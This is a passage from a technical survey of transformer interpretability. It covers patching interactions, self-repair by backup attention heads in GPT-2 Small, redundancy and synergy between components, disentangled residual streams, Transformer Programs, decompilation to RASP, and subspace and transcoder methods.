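Researchers can patch a head in two directions. They can put its output from the changed prompt into the normal run and see how far the score falls, which we will call the breaking effect. Or they can put its normal output into the run on the changed prompt and see how far the score rises, which we will call the restoring effect. The two are related exactly:

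breaking effect = restoring effect + interaction

These are the 8, 2 and 6 we calculated earlier for part A of network P. Researchers use the breaking effect by default, so a typical importance score mixes what a component does by itself with how much the rest of the model amplifies or replaces it.

The table shows the average results for five heads. Layer and head numbers start at zero.

| Head | Restoring effect | Interaction | Breaking effect |
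|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover (layer 9, head 9) | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| Induction head (layer 5, head 5) | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 |
| S-inhibition head (layer 8, head 6) | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 |
| Negative name mover (layer 10, head 7) | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 |
| Backup head (layer 11, head 2) | −0.361 | 0.002 | −0.359 |

This name mover has the largest restoring effect of all 144 heads but ranks only twelfth by breaking effect. Adding its output to the run on the changed prompt helps a lot because no other head is supporting "Mary" there. In the normal run, other heads also support "Mary", so the model depends less on this one. The induction head shows the reverse, because its information about the repeated name raises the score only if the other heads are also processing the normal sentence. The backup head in the last row has almost no interaction by this measure, although it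 reacts strongly when the name movers are removed, as we will see.

For 22 of the 26 heads, the restoring effect also varies so much between prompts that its standard deviation exceeds the size of its average.

#### Similar prompts make the interactions look small

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also ranked all heads by each effect and compared the two rankings using rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders match. In GPT-2 Small, the correlation was 0.996 for a grammar task in which the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural. For the indirect-object task, it was 0.919 when the changed prompt swapped the two names, but 0.509 when it used new names without repeating any. With new names in GPT-2 Medium, the correlation was 0.15.

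They explain this pattern with a bound:

|interaction| ≤ (change in the part's output) × (change in what bypasses the part) × (largest curvature of the later computation)

The changes are the distances between the two prompts' vectors. The curvature measures how nonlinear the later layers are over the relevant range, and it is zero if they are linear there.

In network P, A's output changes by 2, the bypassing number x₂ changes by 3, and the curvature is 1 because the later step multiplies the two. The bound is therefore 6, which equals the interaction. If the baseline is ten times closer to the normal input, at x₁ = 1.8 and x₂ = 2.7, the changes are 0.2 and 0.3. The interaction then becomes a hundred times smaller, falling to 0.06, while the breaking effect becomes only ten times smaller, falling from 8 to 0.8.

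The measurements on GPT-2 Small fit this account. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched output of six heads from its normal value to its changed one, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved.

A correlation of 0.996 is weak evidence that the heads work independently, because the test prompts were almost identical. Similar prompts can also hide important components. When the changed prompt only swaps the two names, all four induction heads in the circuit drop out of the top 26 by breaking effect, including the one that ranks second when the changed prompt has no repeated name. Both prompts still contain a repeated name after the swap, so comparing them can't reveal the heads that detect repetition.

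#### Removing more can do less damage

Single-head scores also poorly predict the effect of removing many heads at once. Replacing the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values from the changed prompt lowers the score by 4.75. Doing the same to the other 118 heads lowers it by 1.44. If the two groups worked independently, replacing both would lower the score by about 6.2, but it falls by 3.68, less than when only the circuit heads are replaced.

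The other heads help a little while the 26-head circuit works, but push towards the wrong name once it stops working. This happened on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so a few odd sentences can't explain it. It seriously complicates describing the 26 heads as a separate module, because whether the other heads help or hurt depends on whether those 26 are working.

### Self-repair

Kevin Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing whole groups of attention heads. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described how later layers compensate for the loss of an attention layer, which they called the "Hydra effect". Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that the shared normalisation scale explains part of this self-repair, but other heads also change their output.

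Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the compensation in GPT-2 Small. They set the outputs of the three name movers to zero and recorded how much each group of heads contributed directly to the score.

| | Normal model | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |
| Model's score | 2.57 | 2.29 |

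Removing the name movers barely changes the score, but it greatly changes the terms that add up to it. The name movers accounted for almost the entire score in the normal model, so subtracting their term and holding the others fixed would predict a score of about 0.05. Removing them actually lowered the score by only 0.28.

The backups gain 1.11 and the other heads gain 1.16, so the documented backups account for only about half of the change. The negative name movers probably explain some of the rest. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that one of them, which normally lowers the score by 1.25, raises it by 0.27 once the name movers are removed.

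To test whether the backups' response matters, Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but froze the eight backups at their normal outputs. The score fell by another 0.57. When they repeated their ablations with the shared normalisation scales frozen, the backups' effects still grew about 80% as much, so most of that growth doesn't come from changes in the scales.

Removing heads together shows how much single-head tests miss:

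| Heads removed | Sum of separate losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Within each group, the losses from removing heads are close to additive. The joint loss exceeds the sum only when both groups are removed, as we would expect if each group can compensate for the loss of the other. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint loss was roughly equal to the sum, so the number of heads removed doesn't by itself explain the excess.

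#### Dormant heads

Backups create a problem for any method that examines only the normal model. Gong and colleagues illustrate it with a small formula:

output = q + (1 − q) · b

Here q is 1 while the primary part is present and 0 once it is removed, and b, the backup's activation, is 1. In the normal state, the output is 1 with or without the backup, and both the slope of the output with respect to b and the backup's term in the sum are zero. A component that appears nowhere in the formula would give the same results. But when q becomes 0, the backup supplies the whole output.

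Their method therefore tests each head with and without the name movers and ranks heads by how much their effect grows when the name movers are removed. It ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. The best standard method they tested on the normal model achieved 67%. When they instead removed sets of three heads other than the name movers, chosen to do similar damage to the model, their method achieved only about 40%, which is worse than chance. The backups thus respond to the loss of these particular name movers rather than to damage in general.

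The method requires knowing which primary heads to remove, though, and its eight top-ranked heads include only four of the eight documented backups. The other four may be unrecognised backups or mistakes. Freezing the method's eight heads reduced the model's performance by 0.90, more than freezing the documented backups did, so at least some of the additional heads seem to take part in the repair.

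### Redundancy and synergy

Two submodules can be redundant or synergistic. They are redundant if they can replace each other, so that removing either one does little harm but removing both does a lot. The loss from removing both is then larger than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. They are synergistic if neither is useful without the other, as in a chain. Removing either one breaks the chain and removing the second does no further harm, so the joint loss is smaller than the sum.

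Vaidyanathan and colleagues found both in GPT-2 Small's early feed-forward blocks. They used the Greater-Than task, which has prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" that the model should complete with a number above 32. The score is the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the invalid ones.

Ablating the feed-forward block of layer 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating that of layer 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. With the layer 1 block already gone, ablating the layer 2 block lowered the score by 0.733 instead of 0.517. This suggests that the two blocks do partly the same work. An earlier account of the Greater-Than circuit by Hanna and colleagues described the early feed-forward blocks largely as a chain, though in that account layer 2 did not rely on layer 1. The layer 0 block does seem to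 feed the next three, since ablating it together with any one of them lowered the score by 0.29 to 0.39 less than the sum of the separate losses.

Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, looked for redundancy and synergy between ten heads of the indirect object circuit. They tested all 1,024 combinations of keeping some heads and replacing the others with their average outputs. Each pair of heads appears in 256 contexts, one for every combination of the other eight. In each context, they compared the benefit of keeping both heads with the sum of the benefits of keeping each alone. They took a pair's largest surplus over that sum as its synergy and its largest shortfall as its redundancy.

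| Pair of heads | Average synergy | Average redundancy |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
| Induction and previous-token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |
| Two S-inhibition heads | 0.200 | 0.039 |
| Duplicate-token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Duplicate-token and previous-token | 0.024 | 0.067 |

The results broadly match the known circuit. S-inhibition heads use what induction heads supply, so these pairs are synergistic. Duplicate-token and induction heads both help detect that a name is repeated, so they can partly replace each other. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same dependence of the S-inhibition heads using a different method. They paired each of the four S-inhibition heads with each of the circuit's nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. In all 36 pairs, the joint loss was smaller than the sum of the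 two separate losses.

Aghilar and colleagues also say that heads with the same role are mostly redundant, but their averages show more synergy than redundancy for both the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. Both measures take the most extreme value across 256 contexts, so they overstate how strongly a pair interacts in the normal model. A pair can also score high on both measures if it is synergistic in one context and redundant in another.

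The sign of an interaction can also be misleading. When Aghilar and colleagues extended their analysis to all 26 heads, pairs of a negative name mover and an S-inhibition head appeared strongly redundant. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found the same sign and investigated the cause. Removing one of the S-inhibition heads cut the harm done by each negative name mover by about half. The negative name movers depend on the S-inhibition heads to do harm, rather than replacing them. This dependence has the same sign as redundancy because removing a harmful head raises the model's task score. An interaction score shows that two parts depend on each other, but we can't tell how without knowing what each part does.

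### Pairs that barely interact

Some pairs of submodules interact only weakly, even in this circuit. Three of the eight backup heads have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an interaction of at most 0.02 between each of these heads and the name movers as a group. This is surprising because the three heads behave much like name movers. They seem to do similar work in parallel with the name movers.

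Other backup heads responded much more. The eight interactions add up to 1.06, and two heads account for 0.86 of that. One of the two is the backup head from the earlier table, which normally lowers the score by 0.36 but raises it by 0.24 after the name movers are removed. The label "backup" therefore covers both heads that contribute more after the removal and heads that contribute about the same as before.

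The pairs of duplicate-token and previous-token heads in Aghilar and colleagues' study also interact only slightly. Gong and colleagues' random sets show that most heads don't interact much on a given task, probably because most of them contribute little to it.

The weights offer another way to look for weak connections. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, computed how well each component's output lines up with what each later component reads. For a matrix W through which one head writes to the stream and a matrix R through which a later head reads from it, the coupling is

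C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is zero if the later head ignores every direction in which the earlier one writes. For randomly oriented matrices, C² averages one divided by the model's width.

A later head can use earlier heads' outputs to form its queries, keys or values. In GPT-2 Small, 65% of head pairs were less strongly coupled through the values than expected by chance, and 25% were more strongly coupled. Through the keys, 34% were less strongly coupled than chance and 55% more strongly. Earlier heads are therefore better placed to influence where a later head attends than what it copies. The additive decomposition doesn't account for this influence on attention because it takes the attention weights as given.

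These figures describe possible channels between components, which the model may not use. A strong coupling may have no effect on any prompt tested so far, and two heads with no direct coupling can still affect each other through a feed-forward block or the normalisation scale. *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) instead calculates interaction strengths for a particular prediction, by tracing credit backwards through the attention and feed-forward blocks. But showing that one component changes what another does still requires an intervention.

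Submodules can depend on one another in larger groups even when their pairwise interactions are weak. Aghilar and colleagues give the example of three random bits and an output that is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The three bits together determine the output, but knowing only one or two of them doesn't help predict it, so every pairwise interaction is zero.

### How far the evidence goes beyond GPT-2

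The most detailed results come from GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters, and mostly from one task, indirect object identification. Vaidyanathan and colleagues point out that the components of the circuit for this task have unusually clear roles, and that roles may be less clear in other models and tasks.

Wang grouped GPT-2 Small's heads by their couplings and found one community of 30 that contains all five of the induction heads identified by their behaviour. Fixing the outputs of these 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy repeated text, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups of the same size from the same layers. Fixing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so heads that do almost nothing individually seem to matter as a group. Wang repeated the experiment on six models, up to Pythia-2.8B, and the community was again essential.

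Gong and colleagues tested eight models outside the GPT-2 family, with up to 8 billion parameters. In each model, they removed the four strongest induction heads and ten more heads chosen by their method. This reduced the model's ability to continue repeated text 1.9 to 22.5 times as much as removing the same four and ten random heads. But in three of the models, choosing the heads with the largest individual effects reduced it more. The experiment shows that many heads contribute to this ability, but it is weaker evidence for dormant backups than the results in GPT-2 Small.

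Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on indirect objects, using five pairs of names. For three pairs, the most important components included both an attention head and a feed-forward block, so Khemais removed one of each, separately and together. The relative difference between the joint effect and the sum of the separate effects was 0.07, 0.12 and 0.33. Three examples are too few to establish what is typical, but they show that clear interactions occur between components in different layers of a more recent model.

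Khemais also trained five small transformers on an artificial task and removed components from two or more layers at once. The frozen calculation, which ignores interactions, was typically off by 0.30 logits. Interactions within single layers and interactions between layers were often larger than that but partly cancelled out. So even an accurate frozen prediction doesn't show that the parts are independent.

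Ren, Lee and Kondor compare whole models differently in *When Do Transformer Components Compose?* They build on a framework that combines probability distributions by adding their log-probabilities, much as submodules' contributions to the logits add up. The framework gives each group of components a score, called the compositional utility gap. A division into groups is "feasible" if no group's score is negative.

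When Ren and colleagues divided components at random, the division was often feasible in Llama 3.1 8B, rarely in Pythia 1.4B, and never in Gemma 2 2B. A search algorithm found a feasible division in nearly every case, including Gemma. After they scrambled the models' weights, both random divisions and the search mostly failed, so the property comes from training, not just the architecture. It also seems to vary a lot between models with similar designs, which is a reason not to generalise from GPT-2. But Ren and colleagues leave open what the score measures, and a feasible division doesn't guarantee that one group would work the same way if another were removed.

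## Can a transformer be rewritten so that its intermediate variables stay separate?

Submodules are hard to separate partly because they all add their outputs to the same residual stream. We could instead give each submodule its own coordinates. Suppose the stream holds (3, 1, −1, −3) and an attention head computes (1, −1, 1, −1). An ordinary transformer stores the sum, (4, 0, 0, −4). A transformer with a "disentangled residual stream" appends the head's output instead, storing (3, 1, −1, −3, 1, −1, 1, −1).

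A later submodule can compute anything from the longer vector that it could compute from the sum. If it multiplies the sum a + b by a matrix W, it gets Wa + Wb. It can get the same result by multiplying the longer vector by two copies of W placed side by side.

### Appending instead of adding

In *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024) formalised and proved this observation for transformers that have only attention blocks and no normalisation. Each such transformer has a disentangled counterpart with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every input. The reverse also holds, because a disentangled transformer is an ordinary one with a very wide residual stream.

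The construction is easiest to follow with one layer and one head. Let xₜ be a vector that has a 1 for the token at position t, another 1 for the position itself, and zeros elsewhere. Let M be the matrix whose columns are the model's token and position embeddings, so that the ordinary stream starts as Mxₜ. With query matrix Q and key matrix K, the head's score for position t′ is (leaving out a constant factor)

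(QMxₜ) · (KMxₜ′) = xₜᵀ (MᵀQᵀKM) xₜ′

The disentangled model stores the product in brackets as one matrix. Its scores are therefore the same as the original's, and so are its attention weights α. It then appends a plain weighted average of the inputs:

zₜ = sum over t′ of α(t, t′) · xₜ′

If V is the matrix that the ordinary head applies to what it copies, and U the output matrix, the ordinary model's logits are

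U(Mxₜ + VMzₜ) = (UM)xₜ + (UVM)zₜ

The disentangled model gets the same logits by multiplying xₜ by UM and zₜ by UVM. With more layers, the same argument applies at each step.

Keeping the variables separate makes the stream much wider. The stream starts with one coordinate for each token in the vocabulary and one for each position. Each head then appends an averaged copy of the whole stream, so a layer with m heads multiplies the width by 1 + m. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, 20 positions and two layers of one head each, the width goes from 30 to 60 to 120. With GPT-2 Small's 50,257 tokens, 1,024 positions and 12 layers of 12 heads, it would reach about 1.2 × 10¹⁸, compared with 768 in the actual model.

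Like the sum for BERT, the disentangled form exists for any weights, including random ones, so its existence isn't evidence about what a model has learned. Rewriting a model in this form also doesn't remove any dependence between its components. In network P, for example, B would still multiply A's output by x₂.

Rewriting does make the weights easier to read, because each coordinate has a fixed meaning. Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer disentangled transformers on sequences in which most tokens depend on one earlier token, called the parent. A hidden graph, the same for all sequences, determines the position of each token's parent. The probabilities of a token given its parent change from sequence to sequence, so the model has to estimate them from the current sequence.

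After training, only three blocks of the weight matrices had large entries. One, in the first layer, reproduced the hidden graph, so each position attended to its parent. The second compared the last token with the parents that the first layer copied, and the third read off the tokens that followed matching parents. The empty blocks make the model understandable, but they result from training on this task, since the theorem allows every block to be full.

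### Models trained to become programs

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) introduced the idea of appending outputs in *Learning Transformer Programs*. They wanted to train transformers that convert automatically into readable code, and they built on RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. The Tracr compiler turns RASP programs into weights, whereas a Transformer Program's weights are learned in training and then converted into code.

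To make this possible, they restrict much more than where a head writes. In the basic version, every variable takes one of k values. A head reads exactly one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value. A table maps each query value to a key value, and the head copies from the closest position with that key value. Each head adds one new variable, so with L layers of H heads the final width is (2 + L × H) × k, which grows far more slowly than in the general construction. Feed-forward blocks become lookup tables, and another type of head counts matches.

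Ordinary training can't handle such all-or-nothing choices directly, so the model starts with mixtures of the options and gradually sharpens them until only one option remains in each. The trained model can then be converted into a Python program that does exactly the same thing, and a programmer can step through it with a standard debugger.

On short inputs, Transformer Programs scored above 99% on five of seven algorithmic tasks, such as reversing and sorting a string, but only 76% on listing letters by frequency. Standard transformers scored higher on most tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to the training procedure, because for many tasks they could write a perfect program by hand that training failed to find.

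The programs that training finds can be hard to understand. One sorting program is about 300 lines long, not counting the weights that turn its variables into answers, and it relies on heuristics. For example, one head attends to a 1 when filling an early position and to a 4 when filling a later one.

*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) shows how useful such code can be and where it stops helping. One program, which counts how often each symbol occurs, got every test sequence right but failed on seven 4s in a row. The code showed that the program counted to seven correctly, but its list of possible answers ended at six because no training example had needed a seven. After retraining with larger counts, all five new models were right on all 335,922 possible inputs within the chosen limits.

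A program for ranking symbols by frequency was harder to explain. Given 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, it should answer 4, 3, 1, but it answered 4, 4, 1. At the second position, the program had counted the 4s correctly, but this count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45. Without the count, 3 would have scored slightly higher than 4, 15.89 to 15.80. The variables are all separate and easy to name, but the error comes from how the final sum weighs them. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke could explain individual answers in this way, but did not recover the full ranking algorithm.

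Transformer Programs are disentangled by design, so they can't tell us how an ordinary transformer computes.

### Translating an ordinary transformer into a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate small GPT-2-type transformers, trained in the standard way, into a dialect of RASP called D-RASP, which keeps the softmax. The translation includes the feed-forward blocks and is exact if we can replace each normalisation with a linear function, as Baroni and colleagues did for GPT-2 with extra training.

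The program starts with two variables, one for the token at each position and one for the position itself. The stream entering the first layer is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. An attention score multiplies two such sums, one for the query and one for the key. Multiplying out gives four terms. With E for the token embeddings and P for the position embeddings, they are:

| Query | Key | Matrix | What it can express |
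|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Token | EᵀQᵀKE | a "b" looks for other "b"s |
| Token | Position | EᵀQᵀKP | a "b" looks at the start of the text |
| Position | Token | PᵀQᵀKE | late positions look for "b"s |
| Position | Position | PᵀQᵀKP | each position looks one place back |

The rows and columns of each matrix stand for tokens or positions, so we can read it as a table. The program has one line for each of these four pairings and applies the softmax to the sum of their scores, so how much one pairing matters still depends on the other three.

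The head uses the resulting weights to average the token variable and the position variable separately, which takes two more lines and creates two new variables. The feed-forward block takes all four variables together as input and produces a fifth. Each of the five then contributes to the logits through its own line, and a last line adds the contributions and turns the sum into probabilities. A model with one layer and one head therefore becomes a program of 13 lines.

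### Sixteen million lines

The program grows extremely fast with depth because it has a separate variable for every path by which information can reach a layer. These are the same kind of paths we found when we expanded the two-head model earlier. A second-layer head could use any of the five variables as its query and any of them as its key, which already makes 25 pairings.

Huang and colleagues count 16,201,616 lines for a model with four layers of four heads. This assumes that each feed-forward block has been split into one operation per input, an approximation they fit and check separately. Each layer then multiplies the number of variables by ten, because it keeps every variable, each of the four heads adds an average of it, and the feed-forward block adds a transformed version of each of these five. The two starting variables become 20, then 200, 2,000 and 20,000. In the last layer,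 each head has 2,000 × 2,000 possible pairings, so the four heads need 16 million lines for their scores alone. If the feed-forward blocks are left whole, as in the exact translation, the same formula gives 331,700 lines.

Shortening the program means finding connections that the model can do without. Each connection gets a gate, and training adjusts all the gates at once to leave as few open as possible while keeping the output close to the original model's. A closed gate passes on a learned constant vector, so the connection no longer carries information about the input. The same training replaces each normalisation's scale with a constant.

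They prune in stages, so they never have to write out the full program. They first remove connections between whole submodules, then individual paths among those that are left, and finally pairings of queries and keys. Afterwards they try to replace the remaining matrices and feed-forward operations with simple ones from a library, such as "same token" or "one position back".

Huang and colleagues test a program by how often it agrees with the original model. An input counts as a match only if the program and the model give the same prediction at every position the model was trained to predict. They call a decompilation successful if at least 90% of inputs match, and they choose the shortest program that meets this threshold. They train the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens but measure agreement on inputs of up to 150.

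### A program in four lines

Pruning reduced the program for finding the most frequent letter in a string from 16 million lines to three. Pruning a one-layer model's 56-line program gave an equivalent three-line program. The three-line program averages all the tokens with equal weights to get each letter's share of the string, then uses these shares to set the logits.

A slightly longer program deals with nested brackets. The letter a stands for an opening bracket and b for a closing one, and brackets may be nested at most four deep. At each step, the model has to say which symbols could come next. The extracted program is:

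```
a1 = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1 = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1 = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line averages the tokens so far with equal weights, so a1 contains the shares of a, b and the marker that starts every input. The second line is a feed-forward operation. It allows another a if the share of a minus the share of b is less than four times the share of the start marker, allows a b if there are more a's than b's, and allows the string to end if there are equally many of each. The last two lines turn the result into a yes or no for each symbol.

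The start marker lets the model measure depth even though it only has each token's share of the text. After four opening brackets, the text contains five tokens, so a has a share of 4/5 and the marker has a share of 1/5. The difference between the shares of a and b is 4/5, which is not less than four times 1/5, so the program doesn't allow a fifth opening bracket. The program agreed with the trained model on at least 99% of inputs.

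The three rules are a human interpretation of the second line. No library operation matched that line, so Huang and colleagues worked out what it does from sample inputs. This method is fairly reliable for a function of three numbers, but would be much less reliable for a function of thousands. Across all their published programs, library operations replaced only 19% of the feed-forward operations, about a third of the attention matrices and 30% of the output matrices.

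The long and short programs both store every variable separately. The long one exists for any weights, as long as the normalisation is linear. The short one is more informative because it might not have existed. It shows that a few paths can reproduce nearly all of the model's answers when every other path carries only a constant. It also nearly meets our earlier standard of few and explicit interactions. Its second line depends completely on its first, as B depends on A in network P, but we can see that dependence and say what passes between them.

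### Where decompilation worked

Huang and colleagues expected decompilation to succeed only for models that still work on inputs longer than those in training. An earlier conjecture held that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program exists for the task. At least one model generalised this way on eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, and the method produced short programs for all eight. The other three tasks were copying strings with repeats, adding binary numbers, and telling whether a string contains an even number of ones. No model generalised on these, and decompilation failed.

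Some of the programs match mechanisms that researchers had already proposed. The program for copying a string without repeated tokens does what an induction head does. It first records at each position which token came before. It then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one, and outputs the token at that position.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten models per task that differed only in their random seeds. The table shows how many generalised, how many they could decompile, and how many different results they got. A "pruned graph" records which submodules remain connected, while a program records only the operations.

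| Task | Generalised | Decompiled | Different pruned graphs | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| Majority of 0s and 1s | 10 | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying in reverse | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Three interleaved majorities | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
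| Counting | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ten models that find the most frequent letter had seven different pruned graphs but the same program. At least on the simplest tasks, different models can carry out the same algorithm in different places, so describing them by submodule would make them look less alike than they are. This may help explain why attention heads differ so much between training runs.

Further training can also make a model's computation less separable without making it noticeably better at its task. One model that copies strings without repeated pairs did so almost perfectly both late in training and at the end, but its algorithm changed. At the earlier point, it compared the current and previous tokens separately and added the two scores. By the end, it used a feed-forward block to combine three tokens into one joint variable, and Huang and colleagues could no longer split that block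 by input.

### Where it failed

Results were more mixed on 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Models generalised on 14 of them, and decompilation succeeded on nine of those 14. It failed on all three where the model didn't generalise.

The method failed on five models that generalised, including one trained on the bracket task with a maximum depth of three. It had worked for depths of two, four and twelve, and changing the 4 in the four-line program to a 3 gives a correct program for depth three, so a short program for the task exists. The method didn't find one in this model because the model relied on its normalisation in a way that no linear replacement could reproduce. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program when the normalisation isn't linear or when a feed-forward block can't be split.

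They nevertheless take the failure to decompile models that don't generalise as evidence that those models use more entangled mechanisms. One objection is that such models behave erratically on long inputs, and no short program could be expected to copy their mistakes. To test this, Huang and colleagues took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but did badly on longer inputs, and required the program to match the model only up to 50 tokens. Three of the six could then be decompiled. The other three still matched on almost no inputs once the normalisation was made linear. Erratic behaviour on long inputs can't fully explain those three failures, but a strong reliance on normalisation might.

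The 90% threshold also applies before the library operations are added, and these can make a program easier to read but less accurate. For one two-layer model trained on three interleaved majority tasks, they lowered the match from 92% to 80%. A four-layer model trained on the same tasks gave a seven-line program that kept a 97% match.

All of these models are tiny, with at most four layers and a width of at most 256, and each learned a single formal task. They also use absolute position encodings, which assign a learned vector to each position and give the program its position variable. Many current language models encode position differently, and the method doesn't yet cover them. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a short program, because its training text is so varied. They suggest that it might contain short programs for particular tasks, citing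 the induction heads that others have found in real language models, but they leave testing this to future work.

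## Are there better units than submodules for separating the computation?

Attention heads and feed-forward blocks are units of the architecture, and training doesn't require each one to do exactly one job. A head may do several jobs or share one with other heads. In either case, its term in the sum doesn't correspond to a single step of the computation, even if we calculate that term exactly. There is a hint of this in the small models that Huang and colleagues decompiled, where models with differently arranged submodules could run the same program.

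Researchers have therefore tried other units, including subspaces of a layer's vector, learned features, and pieces of the weight matrices.

### Subspaces

Saha and colleagues, who test for separate functions by double dissociation, compare three ways of choosing coordinates for a layer's vector. Relabelling only sorts the neurons into groups. Rotation mixes the neurons but preserves all lengths and angles. A reversible linear map can also stretch and shear the space. In each case, they divide the coordinates into one block for each of two tasks, plus a remainder.

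For recurrent networks, they train the map so that a simple readout can do each task from that task's block. At every time step, they then set one block to zero, convert the vector back to neuron activations, and let the network continue running.

One experiment used ten networks, each with 256 neurons, that had learned to judge either the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus, depending on a cue. The dissociation index was near zero with relabelling and rotation, but about 0.28 with general linear maps, using blocks of only 15 dimensions. The table shows the average accuracy after ablations with a general linear map, where guessing would give 50%.

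| Ablated | Motion | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87% | 87% |
| Motion subspace | 51% | 84% |
| Colour subspace | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

Each task depends on its own subspace, but both also need the remainder, so the tasks share some machinery.

Regression, a simpler analysis, would have missed these subspaces. Saha and colleagues also used it to find the single direction that best predicts the motion signal, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for about three quarters of the variation in its signal, yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. As with probes, a direction can carry information that the network does not need.

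A flexible enough map could create a separation that isn't present in the network. To check this, Saha and colleagues replaced each learned map with 100 random maps that stretch the space by the same amounts, and the average index fell from 0.26 to 0.001. When they instead shuffled the correct answers before fitting the map, it was 0.01. The method also found little separation between two tasks that share a computation. In the networks with 11 tasks, one task is to report the stronger of two stimuli, and another is to do so when the stimuli are separated by a delay. No linear map gave an index much above 0.05 for this pair. This result is reassuring, but a full account of the computation would also identify the comparison that both tasks use and the extra memory step in one of them, which a search for two separate subspaces doesn't do.

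For language models, the training data were 3,900 sentences, each paired with a paraphrase and with a sentence that used the same grammatical template but different words. The table shows how much better each subspace was than the other at finding its own kind of match among 627 new sentences and their variants. A score of 0 means no advantage, and 1 means only the intended subspace found matches.

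| Model | Property | Relabelling | Rotation | General linear map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Syntax | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| | Meaning | 0.04 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Pythia-410M | Syntax | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| | Meaning | 0.16 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 XL | Syntax | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| | Meaning | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Groups of neurons are clearly poor units here, and rotation alone recovers most of the separation. But this test, like a probe, doesn't show that the models use the subspaces.

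*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) gives a reason to expect such subspaces in transformers. When the process that generates the training data splits into conditionally independent factors (roughly, separate hidden processes), trained models represent the factors in orthogonal subspaces. When the process doesn't split this way, the models still begin with a factored representation that loses some information, then gradually add the dimensions needed to recover it. This too is representational disentanglement, so it doesn't establish what later layers do with the factors.

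### Features from a replacement model

A transcoder is a substitute for a feed-forward block. It approximates the block's output as

FFN(x) ≈ sum over features k of fₖ(x) · dₖ

where each fₖ is a simple function that is zero for most inputs and each dₖ is a fixed vector. Training adjusts both so that the sum matches the block's output while few features are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks. Substituting transcoders for all the feed-forward blocks gives a replacement model. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how strongly the active features influence each other and the prediction on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues' graph for the made-up acronym was of this kind.

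Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that transcoders have a different functional form from the network they are supposed to explain. Transcoders are much wider than the original blocks and often use different non-linear functions, so they can carry out computations that the original blocks can't. Matching a block's outputs therefore doesn't show that a transcoder computes them the same way. One symptom is "feature splitting", where training tends to replace a broad feature with several narrow ones when the transcoder has room for more features. In the extreme, this could amount to memorising the data, with a separate feature for each training example. An engineer also can't tell from the features which of the model's weights to change.

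A transcoder's different form isn't a defect in itself, because causal abstraction allows an explanation to differ in form from the model it explains. RASP programs, for example, look nothing like a transformer. But training only matches the transcoder's outputs to the original's, so Ameisen and colleagues also check their graphs by intervening in the original model.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition keeps the network's original architecture and divides up its weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in January 2025. Suppose a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may lie in several layers, but together they form one component of the full list of weights. Removing this component should leave the output unchanged on inputs that don't use the fact.

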